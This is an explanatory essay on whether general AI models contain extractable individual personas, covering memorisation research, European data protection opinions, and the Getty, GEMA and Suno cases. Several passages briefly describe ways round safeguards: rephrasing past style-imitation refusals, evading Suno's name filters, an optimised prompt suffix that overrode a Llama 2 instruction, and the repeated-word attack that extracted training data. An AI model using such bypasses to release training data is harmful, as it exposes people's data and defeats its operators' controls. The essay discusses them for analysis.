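# When Does a General AI Model Contain an Extractable Individual Persona?

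## What it would mean for a model to contain a person

Developers train a general AI model on data from many people and for many uses, without aiming to reproduce any one person. The large language models behind chatbots are general models, as are many systems that generate pictures or songs. Users sometimes recognise a particular person in the output, by a novelist's sentences, a singer's voice or a politician's way of avoiding questions. Engineers, lawyers and the people concerned disagree about whether that person is then in the model, and much of the disagreement is about what "in" means.

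### How a general model learns

A language model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. Training starts from weights that produce gibberish. The training software feeds in the beginning of a document, and the network returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software then adjusts the weights slightly so that the one that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Mathematically, this lowers the average of −log p(next fragment | everything before it) over the training set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

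Every document adjusts the same shared weights, and training does not create a separate entry for each newspaper or person. Experiments are needed to determine whether something like an entry forms anyway. The weights have room for a lot of detail. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists about one trillion weights for Kimi K2.5 and 744 billion for GLM-5, two Chinese models from early 2026. It lists the number for Claude and Gemini models as "Unknown", since their developers do not disclose it.

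*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting text well requires simulating the people who write it. On this account, a model needs some internal model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches well, and to continue a forum thread it has to simulate the people posting, including their goals and writing habits. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate personas, and it counts real humans among them. But Obama left an enormous record under his own name, while an anonymous forum poster may have left only three messages earlier in the thread. A model can continue that thread by picking up the poster's manner from those messages, without having stored anything about the poster. A model could therefore imitate almost anyone while storing information about very few specific people.

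Fine-tuning follows pre-training and means training the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, but anyone with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service can use it for other purposes. Finally, a company builds the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Much confusion about who is "in" an AI comes from testing the system and drawing conclusions about the model.

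### Three places a likeness can come from

Wendy Orrock is an invented columnist who has written seven hundred words a week for a regional newspaper for eighteen years, mostly about buses, the harbour board and hedges. The newspaper's website carries all of her roughly nine hundred columns, which together make up less than a millionth of a trillion-word training set. A few readers' letters and one unfriendly blog also discuss her. Someone now wants an Orrock column on a subject she never covered, a plan to charge visitors for parking on the seafront.

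The quickest way is to type only her name and the subject, which is called a name prompt. With web search switched off, anything Orrock-like in the result comes from the weights or from luck. Luck matters because the model may well produce a competent grumpy column of the kind any local paper prints, and a reader who had never heard of Orrock would have no reason to complain.

The user can also paste twenty of her columns into the prompt and ask for another. The likeness then comes from the visible text of the prompt, and the weights contribute a general ability to continue in a given style. Retrieval automates the pasting. Software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt before the model runs. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (Der Bayerische Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz),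 makes the same distinction between the model and outside sources. A language model by itself draws on its training data, the prompts and perhaps the conversation so far, and retrieval adds document collections or databases outside the model. *LLMs with retrieval augmented generation*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues against treating retrieval as a kind of training, because the model does not change. Deleting the twenty columns from the store removes that source of the likeness.

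The remaining way is to fine-tune a model on Orrock's columns. The product is often an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the general model when attached. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) bought the complete works of thirty living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. The median cost, including the generation of 100,000 words of new text, was $81 per author. Within the range they tried, how much an author had written made little difference to the result.

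These three routes can look alike to a user. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) trains a model on prompts that contain an author's name and a bare instruction to write a literary paragraph, paired with that author's real passages. Afterward, the name and a summary of the wanted content are enough to request the style. A user who typed such a prompt might conclude that the model had absorbed the author through ordinary training on everyone, when somebody had trained it on that author deliberately. Web access misleads in a similar way, because a chatbot that looks Orrock up without saying so may imitate her well even if its weights hold nothing about her.

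### What the word "persona" runs together

An individual persona here means the facts, style, opinions and ways of responding that together distinguish one real person. For testing, it is better to split this into four parts: facts about the person, their exact words, their style or voice, and how they would judge a new question. People who say that a model "has" someone usually mean one of these and assume that the others come with it, but a model can have one without the others.

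A model might output correctly that Orrock fell out with the harbour board in 2014 and still be unable to write a sentence that sounds like her. Something of the sort shows up with famous people. When Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, gave GPT-4.1 only a public figure's name, it got 85.9% of multiple-choice questions drawn from that person's interviews right, while its free answers matched the real ones much more loosely. (Some of the 85.9% is surely good guessing.)

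A model can also reproduce a person's exact words while containing very little else of that person. Suppose one of Orrock's sentences about a bus shelter became a joke that hundreds of websites copied without naming her. A model could complete the sentence perfectly, which researchers call verbatim memorisation, without connecting it to any author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues provide direct evidence that a model can capture an author's style without copying the author's words. They showed readers two excerpts, one by a writer from a leading US creative writing programme and one by a fine-tuned model, next to the original author's passage, and asked which better caught the author's voice. Other writers from those programmes, judging blind, had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the model's excerpt. The generated passages overlapped little with the originals, scoring 0.16 to 0.23 on ROUGE-L,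 a measure that runs from 0 for no shared sequence of words to 1 for identical text. A search for copied sentences can therefore find almost nothing even when trained readers clearly recognise the author's voice. Because those readers compared the model with human imitators, the result does not show that the model equals the authors themselves.

Judgement is the hardest to identify. A model may predict that Orrock would oppose the parking charge, and be right, only because most columnists in seaside towns would. It can also reproduce her manner but get her opinions wrong. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of one volunteer's ten years of private messages, found that fine-tuning helped mainly with the tone of everyday chat and retrieval with the volunteer's opinions. This may be because every message a person sends has a tone, whereas their view on a particular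 question may appear in only two messages out of seventy thousand, so it helps to have those two in the prompt.

### A working definition

Extraction means getting a model to produce something specific to a person or text that the prompt did not supply. Putting that together with the four components gives a definition to test:

*An individual persona is extractable from a model when a short key, such as a name, yields behaviour that is specific to that person, faithful to them, and due to their data.*

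Requiring a short key rules out prompts that paste in Orrock's columns. Twenty columns come to fourteen thousand words, and a model that imitates her after reading them has shown only that it is a good mimic. If the prompt is just her two-word name, the rest of the imitation has to come from the weights. Descriptions such as "the harbour-board woman from the regional paper, the one who hates hedges" fall in between, because the more the user types, the less the weights have to supply.

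Intuition is least reliable when judging whether an imitation is "specific" to one person. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked several models to imitate some four hundred ordinary writers, including fifty news reporters, using five samples from each writer and a summary of the text to write. They then trained a classifier to guess the author. As a baseline, they repeated the exercise with four of the models, giving them only the summary. For the reporters, the classifier still put the right name among its top five guesses 84 to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although the models had received neither the reporter's name nor any of the reporter's prose. Reporters tend to cover the same subjects, so the classifier could identify them by the topic in the summary. Adding the five samples raised the figure by at most seven points. For office emails,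 the samples raised it by around thirty points, which is some evidence that the models imitated style. A test that has learned that Orrock writes about the harbour board will find that any imitation of her column on that subject "sounds like her", so a claim of specificity needs a comparison with text generated without her samples.

Fidelity, meaning how closely the output matches what the person said or would say, also needs a baseline and a judge. Before fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and colleagues tried prompting with twenty sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. The trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations (an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 would mean no preference and lower values favour the humans), whereas college-educated general readers saw no significant difference in style. In Guo and colleagues' study, friends of the volunteer ranked the real replies first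 most often, and strangers did not. Software can be a stricter judge than either group, as *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports. A likeness that deceives people who do not know Orrock is enough for some frauds, but it is weak evidence that the model contains her.

The last condition, that the behaviour is due to the person's data, rules out coincidence and stereotype. In principle, one could test it by retraining the model without Orrock's data and checking whether the likeness goes away, but almost nobody can afford to do this at full scale. It is also unclear exactly what counts as her data, because the unfriendly blog quotes her at length, and leaving out her own columns would not remove those quotations from the training set.

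A model fine-tuned on Orrock's columns could easily meet every part of this definition, at least for her style. But it would no longer be a general model in the relevant sense, and its success would be no evidence about the model it started from. The definition is useful only when the tester knows which weights are being tested and has detached any adapter. Developers also train some models to refuse requests for text "in the style of" a named author, as Chakrabarty and colleagues note, and rephrasing can get around the refusal. A refusal therefore does not show whether there was anything to extract.

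### Who needs an answer

In March 2026 the investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued Superhuman, the company behind the writing tool Grammarly. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026) reports that the tool's "Expert Review" feature offered comments in the names of authors, journalists, editors and lawyers who didn't know about it and hadn't consented. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* says the names ranged from Stephen King to obscure academics. The company withdrew the feature but told The Atlantic that the claims were without merit, according to Angwin's newsletter, *Updates from Julia*. Her suit relies on New York and California right of publicity laws, which concern the commercial use of a person's name and identity, so she might win even if no model's weights contain anything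 specific to her.

If Orrock asks an AI company to remove her from its systems, the company has to find out what there is to remove. It can quickly delete her columns from a retrieval store or discard an adapter. But if the likeness is in the general weights, the company has to either train the model again or try to alter the weights, which may not work. Developers also need to know what they can truthfully promise her and their customers.

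Courts have to decide which of the four components the law protects. US copyright covers an author's expression but not style, so Orrock's legal position depends on whether a model recites her columns or only has her voice. Musicians suing the song generator Suno raise a related question about sound. Safety researchers also have a stake in the definition. If Marks and colleagues are right that an AI assistant is one of a vast number of characters a model can take on, then safety work includes finding out what the others are. An auditor who wants to know whether they include real, identifiable people needs a criterion for when a model contains one.

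There are four competing views of what it means for a model to contain a person. On the first, a general model holds patterns that thousands of writers share, and it does not contain Orrock. On the second, a model contains whatever somebody can draw out of it, so it contains her if any prompt can reproduce her words or manner. On the third, which is stricter, it contains her only if training without her data would have produced a model that behaves differently. On the fourth, the weights don't matter, and replication happens when a company builds and sells a product to stand in for her.

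## The view that a general model holds patterns, not people

On the first view, Orrock's columns help a model learn how English works and how local columnists complain, but the finished weights contain nothing about her. A German data protection authority has adopted a version of this view for text, and an English judge has adopted one for images.

### Mia Müller in fragments

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the fullest legal statement of the view. It begins by explaining that software splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each token with a number. Its example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these fragments is specific to Mia Müller; "ogen", for instance, also ends "personenbezogen" ("relating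 to a person").

Training then sets the numbers that relate tokens to one another. These numbers reflect facts about German, such as that in some contexts "ller" follows "Mü" (making "Müller") more often than "he" does (making "Mühe", or effort). The authority concludes that training causes a "loss of concrete characteristics and references to specific individuals" and leaves general patterns.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice has found that exam answers, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers can meet this definition, since each points to a person or to something they own. The authority argues that tokens and the numbers linking them do not point to anyone, so a language model stores no personal data. On this view, Mia Müller can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot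 outputs about her, but she has no such rights over the model. Denmark's authority took the same position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregates.

The argument from tokens does not show that a model holds no information about a particular person. A text file of the same sentence also contains no Mia Müller if one looks at each letter separately, because the information about her is in the order of the letters. In a language model, such information would appear in the probability of the next token given everything before it. If "gelogen" is much more probable after "Mia Müller hat" than after "Anna Müller hat" or "Mia Schmidt hat", the weights carry information about Mia Müller, in whatever form. The paper's examples are links between fragments of a single word, "Mü" with "ller" and "gel" with "ogen", which are among the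 least personal relationships in the sentence. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment in which adjusting one component made a chatbot's answers revolve around the Golden Gate Bridge. The authority takes this to show that nobody can safely adjust particular weights, but it is also evidence that a model can contain something specific to one bridge.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reject the legal step as well. They point out that a JPEG file can be personal data even though nobody can read its contents directly. Their example is GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, which completes "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump", a word that no rule of English supplies. Other regulators have not uniformly adopted Hamburg's view either. The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg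 accepts that people may be identifiable from numerically coded data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. As Nolte and colleagues describe the European Data Protection Board's opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and whether it is depends on how much effort extraction takes.

In reply to evidence of extraction, Hamburg notes that output can match training data by coincidence, and that a deliberate attack takes expertise, money and access to the training data for checking, so a court might treat it as a disproportionate effort. The point about coincidence is a fair warning about evidence, but the point about effort concerns what the law should count and does not show that the information is absent. Hamburg's paper also associates leaks with fine-tuned models, whereas *Beyond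 Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which GPT-2, a general model, reproduced people's contact details word for word.

### Getty v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Burges Salmon's *getty images v stability ai getty granted permission to appeal* explains that Getty withdrew its claim about the training because Stability had trained the model outside the UK. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

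Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy, and described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

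The court never had to test the facts behind this apparent support for the patterns view, because both sides accepted that the weights do not store the pictures' visual information. Barry Sookman's *copyright infringement and ai insights from stability ai v getty* (2025) adds that the judge quoted unchallenged expert evidence on why training does not store the data. Other parts of the judgment fit that view less well. Stable Diffusion had produced pictures bearing Getty's watermark, which the judge said it could not have done unless watermarked pictures were in the training data. She also quoted a February 2023 email in which a Stability employee called models then in development "not releasable", partly because they were replicating logos and copyrighted artworks. Watermarks are an odd case, though, because the same mark appears on so many pictures that learning it means learning both a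 pattern and a particular thing.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the appeal raised a new question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The hearing was due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty has never argued that the weights contain its pictures. If it wins, the model will be an infringing copy because of how Stability made it, which won't weaken the view that the model holds only patterns.

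### How much room the weights have

Arithmetic supports the view better than either legal document does. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's weights can store. They counted a text as memorised to the extent that the model made it possible to encode the text in fewer bits. A good model can compress ordinary English even if the passage wasn't in its training data, so they began with unpredictable sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704, and any reduction has to come from having stored that sequence. When they trained small models on larger and larger sets of these sequences, the amount memorised rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

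For scale, they mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. Applying the estimate to it gives:

- Total capacity: 8 × 10⁹ weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.
- Capacity per training token: 2.9 × 10¹⁰ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 0.002 bits.

That is roughly one bit for every five hundred tokens. The nine hundred columns Orrock wrote over eighteen years come to 630,000 words, or perhaps 840,000 tokens, so her equal share is about 1,600 bits, enough to store about thirty words of plain text.

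The estimate of 3.6 depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 bits per weight in experiments with random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) derives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work. Orrock's share is tiny on any of these figures. The size of the model makes more difference. A model with a trillion weights, as Kimi K2.5 has, would have 125 times the room if its developer trained it on the same amount of text, and Orrock's share would grow to about 25 kilobytes, or six whole columns. (This stretches a long way a figure that Morris and colleagues measured on models of at most 20 million weights.)

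Limited capacity also changes what a model learns. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, memorisation fell and the models got better at predicting passages they had never seen. One explanation is that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between them. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training data almost exactly as often as passages from outside it. The patterns view predicts this result, which is the best experimental support for it.

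### Unequal shares

Dividing the capacity by the number of tokens assumes that every token gets the same share, but training allocates capacity unevenly. A passage that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times in the average error that training lowers, so storing it reduces that error a thousand times as much as if it occurred once. Unusual text also takes up extra capacity, because shared patterns predict it badly and storing its particulars may be the only way to reduce the error. The experiments that KC and colleagues cite found more memorisation both for duplicated passages and for rare or unique ones.

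Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, and they limit their conclusions about detecting training data to the average passage. Their result therefore does not cover Orrock's sentence about the bus shelter, which hundreds of websites copied, or people about whom thousands of pages repeat the same facts. If a model with 3.6 gigabytes of capacity used a tenth of it on individuals, at ten kilobytes each (about 1,700 words), it could store information about 36,000 people. They might include every well-known politician and novelist but not Orrock.

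A persona may also take far less space to store than the writing it came from. Identifying one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits. A model trained on everyone already represents traits such as dry humour, short paragraphs and impatience with committees, and it could describe a columnist by her position on a scale for each. With a hundred hypothetical scales of sixteen settings each, a description would take 400 bits, a quarter of Orrock's equal share in the smaller model. The capacity argument is clearly much stronger against a model storing her columns than against it storing her manner. Such a description would also make patterns and people hard to distinguish, because a combination of settings that her name reliably produced would be about her even though thousands of writers share the pattern behind each scale.

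### Composed on the night

A defender of the view can answer that the weights contain no such combination, because the model puts the character together when it runs. Hamburg's paper makes a similar point, that a language model's output is "created" rather than fetched from a database. An actor who plays Orrock composes the part from a trained voice, a general understanding of people and perhaps some notes, and has no ready-made Orrock inside. The same comparison fits Marks and colleagues' account of personas as characters that a model simulates.

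A model composes all of its output, including perfect recitation. When Morris and colleagues trained models on very small sets of text, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. They did so by calculating one probability after another, exactly as they would for a new sentence. The way a model produces text therefore does not show whether it is using something stored.

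The actor comparison is more useful if one asks what the actor had to know beforehand. A good actor who has never heard of Wendy Orrock can play her from a page of notes about a columnist who hates hedges. Given only her name, an actor who has never read her can only play a generic grumpy columnist. If the performance includes her quarrel with the harbour board in 2014, the actor must have known about it before going on stage, even though the performance is new each night. Similarly, GPT-J computes the word "Trump" afresh each time but still depends on stored information about one man.

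The equivalent test for a model is to compare a prompt that names Orrock with one that uses an invented name and describes her job and town. Anything her name adds beyond the description must come from stored information about her or about people with similar names.

### What would count against the view

The contact details extracted from GPT-2 refute the claim that general models store nothing about any individual. It could still be true that people with an ordinary amount of text online leave only a slight influence on shared patterns, but several findings would count against this narrower claim too.

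One piece of evidence would be a fact that Orrock's job and town do not imply, such as the year of the quarrel, if a model gave that year in response to her name far more often than for invented columnists. A tester could also give the model the openings of her columns, some from the training data and some written after training ended, and compare how accurately it continued them. Her style and subjects would be much the same in both groups, so clearly higher accuracy on the older columns would point to stored text, provided those columns had not been widely copied.

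To test her style, readers who know her work could compare two columns on the parking charge, one prompted with her name and the other with a description of a grumpy columnist in a seaside town, without being told which is which. If they regularly picked the first as hers, the name would have added something that the description did not. The tester would need to repeat these tests with many ordinary writers, since one success might be luck. Failures would be harder to interpret, because one prompt may draw out a good deal about a writer where another draws out nothing.

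## The view that a model contains whatever can be drawn out of it

Suppose a user types the first ten words of one of Orrock's columns, with web search switched off, and a model returns the other 690. The user did not supply those 690 words, so they must have come from the model's weights. Supporters of the second view conclude that the column was in the model all along, even though the weights are a list of numbers that doesn't look like a column.

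### Nowhere else to come from

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, make this argument for copyright lawyers. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The memorising happens during training, and the output only reveals it.

Their clearest example comes from a 2023 study in which researchers at Google DeepMind prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with only the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. The model produced a grainy, slightly shifted version of a particular photograph of her from the training set. Countless other pictures would have suited the prompt, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The weights evidently held this photograph, although both sides in the Getty case accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights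 stored no pictures.

The argument does not require people to be able to read the weights. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the perforated rolls of a player piano were not copies of the music, partly because nobody reads them like sheet music. Congress overrode that result the next year. People cannot read a record's groove by eye either, and US law counts an object as a copy if a machine can make the work perceptible from it.

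The economist Tyler Cowen objected that this proves too much. With sufficiently exact instructions for measuring a toothpick and translating the result into English, one could find today's New York Times in it, yet nobody would sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that such instructions would have to contain the newspaper. A toothpick can yield any text this way, but a model yields only some texts. They illustrate the point with a control in which ChatGPT, when told to, repeated the opening words of *Star Trek* and their own parody about spices and recipes equally well. The parody was almost certainly not in the training data, so repeating a prompt is not evidence that the model memorized the text.

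A model can also contain material that nobody knows how to reach. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output long passages of training data. They recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200 before OpenAI changed the system. When the word was "book", one output included a biography of the fantasy author Holly Black. The weights evidently contained that text, but someone looking for it would have had no reason to type "book" fifty times. A prompt that retrieves text about a person therefore need not include the person's name.

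Cooper and Grimmelmann limit their claim to near-exact copies. They exclude AI pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford because, although anyone would recognise Vader, no such picture existed to memorise. The same would be true of an Orrock column about the new parking charge. Copyright also covers different features from those that matter for a persona. In earlier work they noted that the most obvious likeness between the two pictures of Lotz is her face and hair, which the photographer's copyright does not cover.

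### How much the prompt gives away

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turn the answer to the toothpick into a measurement. They take a text and look for the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it.

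They count the text as memorised if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1. A search program starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the text more probable. If the prompt produces the text, the program tries a prompt one token shorter. Otherwise, it tries a prompt five tokens longer. Because the program can miss a shorter prompt that works, it may understate the ratio.

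Suppose Orrock's sentence about the bus shelter is 30 tokens long and a six-token prompt produces it. The ratio is 30 ÷ 6 = 5, so the sentence counts as memorised. If the only prompt that works is "Repeat after me" followed by the whole sentence, the prompt is perhaps 34 tokens long and the ratio is 0.9.

But token counts are only a rough measure of information. The search program can pick any token from a vocabulary of, say, 32,000, so each one can carry log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. A good model can encode ordinary English in about 3 bits per token. Six tokens of optimised gibberish could therefore carry the 90 bits needed for the thirty-token sentence, so the prompt might in principle encode the whole sentence. Six tokens of plain English carry about 18 bits, so the other 72 or so would have to come from the weights.

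The experiments suggest that such coding is not a serious problem in practice. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the search on sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, and it never found a prompt shorter than the sentence. It also never found a shorter prompt for random strings of tokens, but the news sentences are the more useful control because they are as predictable as the prose in the training data. With a model of 1.4 billion weights, the search did find shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

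A short prompt can also work because the output follows a rule. "Count from 1 to 1000" produces thousands of tokens that nobody would call memorised, and Schwarzschild and colleagues set such prompts aside. One of their own positive cases is similar, a Wikipedia sentence identifying the Burton as a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. Wikipedia describes many old American buildings in nearly the same words, so the model may have needed little beyond the name and the city. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to whatever compression another language model achieves without having seen the text. The test would then count a sentence as memorised only if the model compressed it further than general knowledge of Wikipedia's style allows.

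### One politician is enough

European regulators apply the retrieval argument to personal data. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national authorities sit, whether a model trained on personal data falls outside the legal definition of such data. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must decide case by case. It said that a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice is never anonymous. For models with no such purpose, the Board accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a form that looks nothing like the original.

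Such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that somebody will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user will obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. An authority assessing either likelihood has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. This test is more lenient than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which covers any possible method, including those not yet invented.

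The test is also severe because it has to hold for every individual. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) points out that one public figure whose data is easier to extract can make the entire model non-anonymous. Any chatbot that can name the president of the United States would seem to be at risk. Nolte and colleagues welcome the consequences, which on their reading include treating uploading, downloading or fine-tuning such a model as processing personal data. They used the president's surname as their example to avoid exposing anyone less known, and they add that the argument works for any person. It does work for any person whose data the model has kept, but for someone like Orrock that is the point in dispute, and a finding that the model is not anonymous does not show whether she is in it.

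The Board also counts inaccurate data. Since weights represent statistical relationships, a query may produce a false statement that the model has inferred about a real person, which is a legitimate legal concern. But a false statement is weak evidence that the model stores information about that person. If a model invents a drink-driving conviction for Orrock, it may be drawing on what it has learned about columnists or people in general.

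### Song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025, a German court accepted the retrieval argument for exact words. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries. The court was convinced that the lyrics are, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* puts it, "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found two acts of copying, one in the model and one in the delivery of the lyrics to the user. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

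Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". If every token in a thirty-token line has a probability of 99%, encoding the whole line with the model takes less than half a bit, compared with about 90 bits for thirty tokens of ordinary prose. General knowledge of how German pop songs go could not produce probabilities that high.

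The same court ruled against the song generator Suno in July 2026. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) lists "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail, and argues that the ruling directly contradicts the Getty judgment. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the London judge worked from an agreed premise that the weights stored no pictures, whereas the Munich judges had evidence of songs coming out of the model.

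These rulings concern hit songs whose lyrics appear all over the web, where one would expect memorisation to be strongest. They also protect songs rather than songwriters. In the OpenAI case, the court dismissed GEMA's additional claims under the general right of personality, which concerned altered lyrics with a false attribution.

### Isbell v. Suno

Four American musicians, Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle, extended the argument from works to identities when they sued Suno in a Massachusetts federal court on 31 August 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on right of publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric data, and makes no copyright claim. They allege that Suno trained its models on recordings paired with the performers' names and traits, so that a name became a "retrieval key" to a set of representations of that performer. They do not try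 to show that any output copies a recording, and they say that none of their claims depends on it. They argue that whatever identifies the musician in the output must come from what Suno built, because "nothing but the name went in".

In one demonstration, the plaintiffs entered only "buddy guy", the name of the Chicago blues guitarist and singer. Suno's software returned a song called "Stone Blues in My Shoes" and described it as slow, vintage electric Chicago blues with raw male vocals. The plaintiffs hear Guy's timbre and phrasing in the voice. In another demonstration, they compared the results for two Chicago rappers. Common's legal name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, produced reflective hip-hop with soul samples, while Chief Keef's name produced drill, a bleak, minimal style.

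In July, before the suit, a Suno spokesperson said that the company does not use artist names "as a category of training metadata" and that filters block prompts containing the names of artists, songs or albums. The plaintiffs report that users can evade the filters, and argue that even a perfect filter would only restrict what users see and leave the encoding in place.

They are right in principle on that last point, and an experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrates it. They instructed a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused to. A short optimised addition to the prompt still brought out the same sixteen-word quotation, which is unsurprising, since the instruction had not changed the model's weights. But the researchers had already established that the model contained the quotation, and a refusal or a filter is not by itself evidence that the content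 is there.

In November Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The judge refused, and the Chicks and fifteen other artists joined the suit (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The refusal lets the case proceed but does not establish that the allegations are true.

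### Buddy Guy or Chicago blues

The answer here depends on how much of the song is specific to Buddy Guy, which the prompt-length test does not measure. A two-word prompt produced a whole song, so the ratio of output to prompt is very large, but it would be just as large for the prompt "Chicago blues".

The music model itself may hold very little about a named musician. A product can include a text component that rewrites the user's prompt before the music model receives it. If this component replaces "buddy guy" with "electric Chicago blues, male vocals", the music model never receives the name and may hold nothing connected with it. Suno's product can clearly do something similar. When its filter catches Taylor Swift's name, a message suggests "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop" instead. The plaintiffs take this as proof that the system recognises her. It does, but a table listing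 genres for each musician would be enough to produce that message.

A match of genre would not help the plaintiffs anyway, since they expressly disclaim ownership of genres and styles. The comparison between Common and Chief Keef is the closest thing to a control in the *Class Action Complaint*, but the two men work in different kinds of rap, and the cited songs came from different versions of Suno's model. Any lyricist given a three-word name could have written "three names, one man", the phrase in the lyrics for Common that the plaintiffs read as a sign that the system had identified him.

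Some of the details look like general patterns in the software's output. ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026) mentions an Isbell-style song called "Paper Bell". "Bell" could come from the spelling of his surname, and "Paper" also begins titles that Suno produced for Taylor Swift ("Paper Crown") and the jazz composer Maria Schneider ("Paper Swans"). Other details are harder to dismiss. Michael Jackson's name led to a picture of a white glove and songs about a moonwalk, which no genre label would supply. But a language model that writes titles and lyrics could have information about the glove even if the music model had none about Jackson's voice. In that case, the demonstration would show that the product contains a fact about him, which is only one part of a persona.

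The comparison suggested for Orrock, between her name and a description of her, can be adapted to Buddy Guy with several control prompts:

- An invented name of the same sort, such as "Sonny Gale". If it also produces Chicago blues, the sound of the name may be doing the work.
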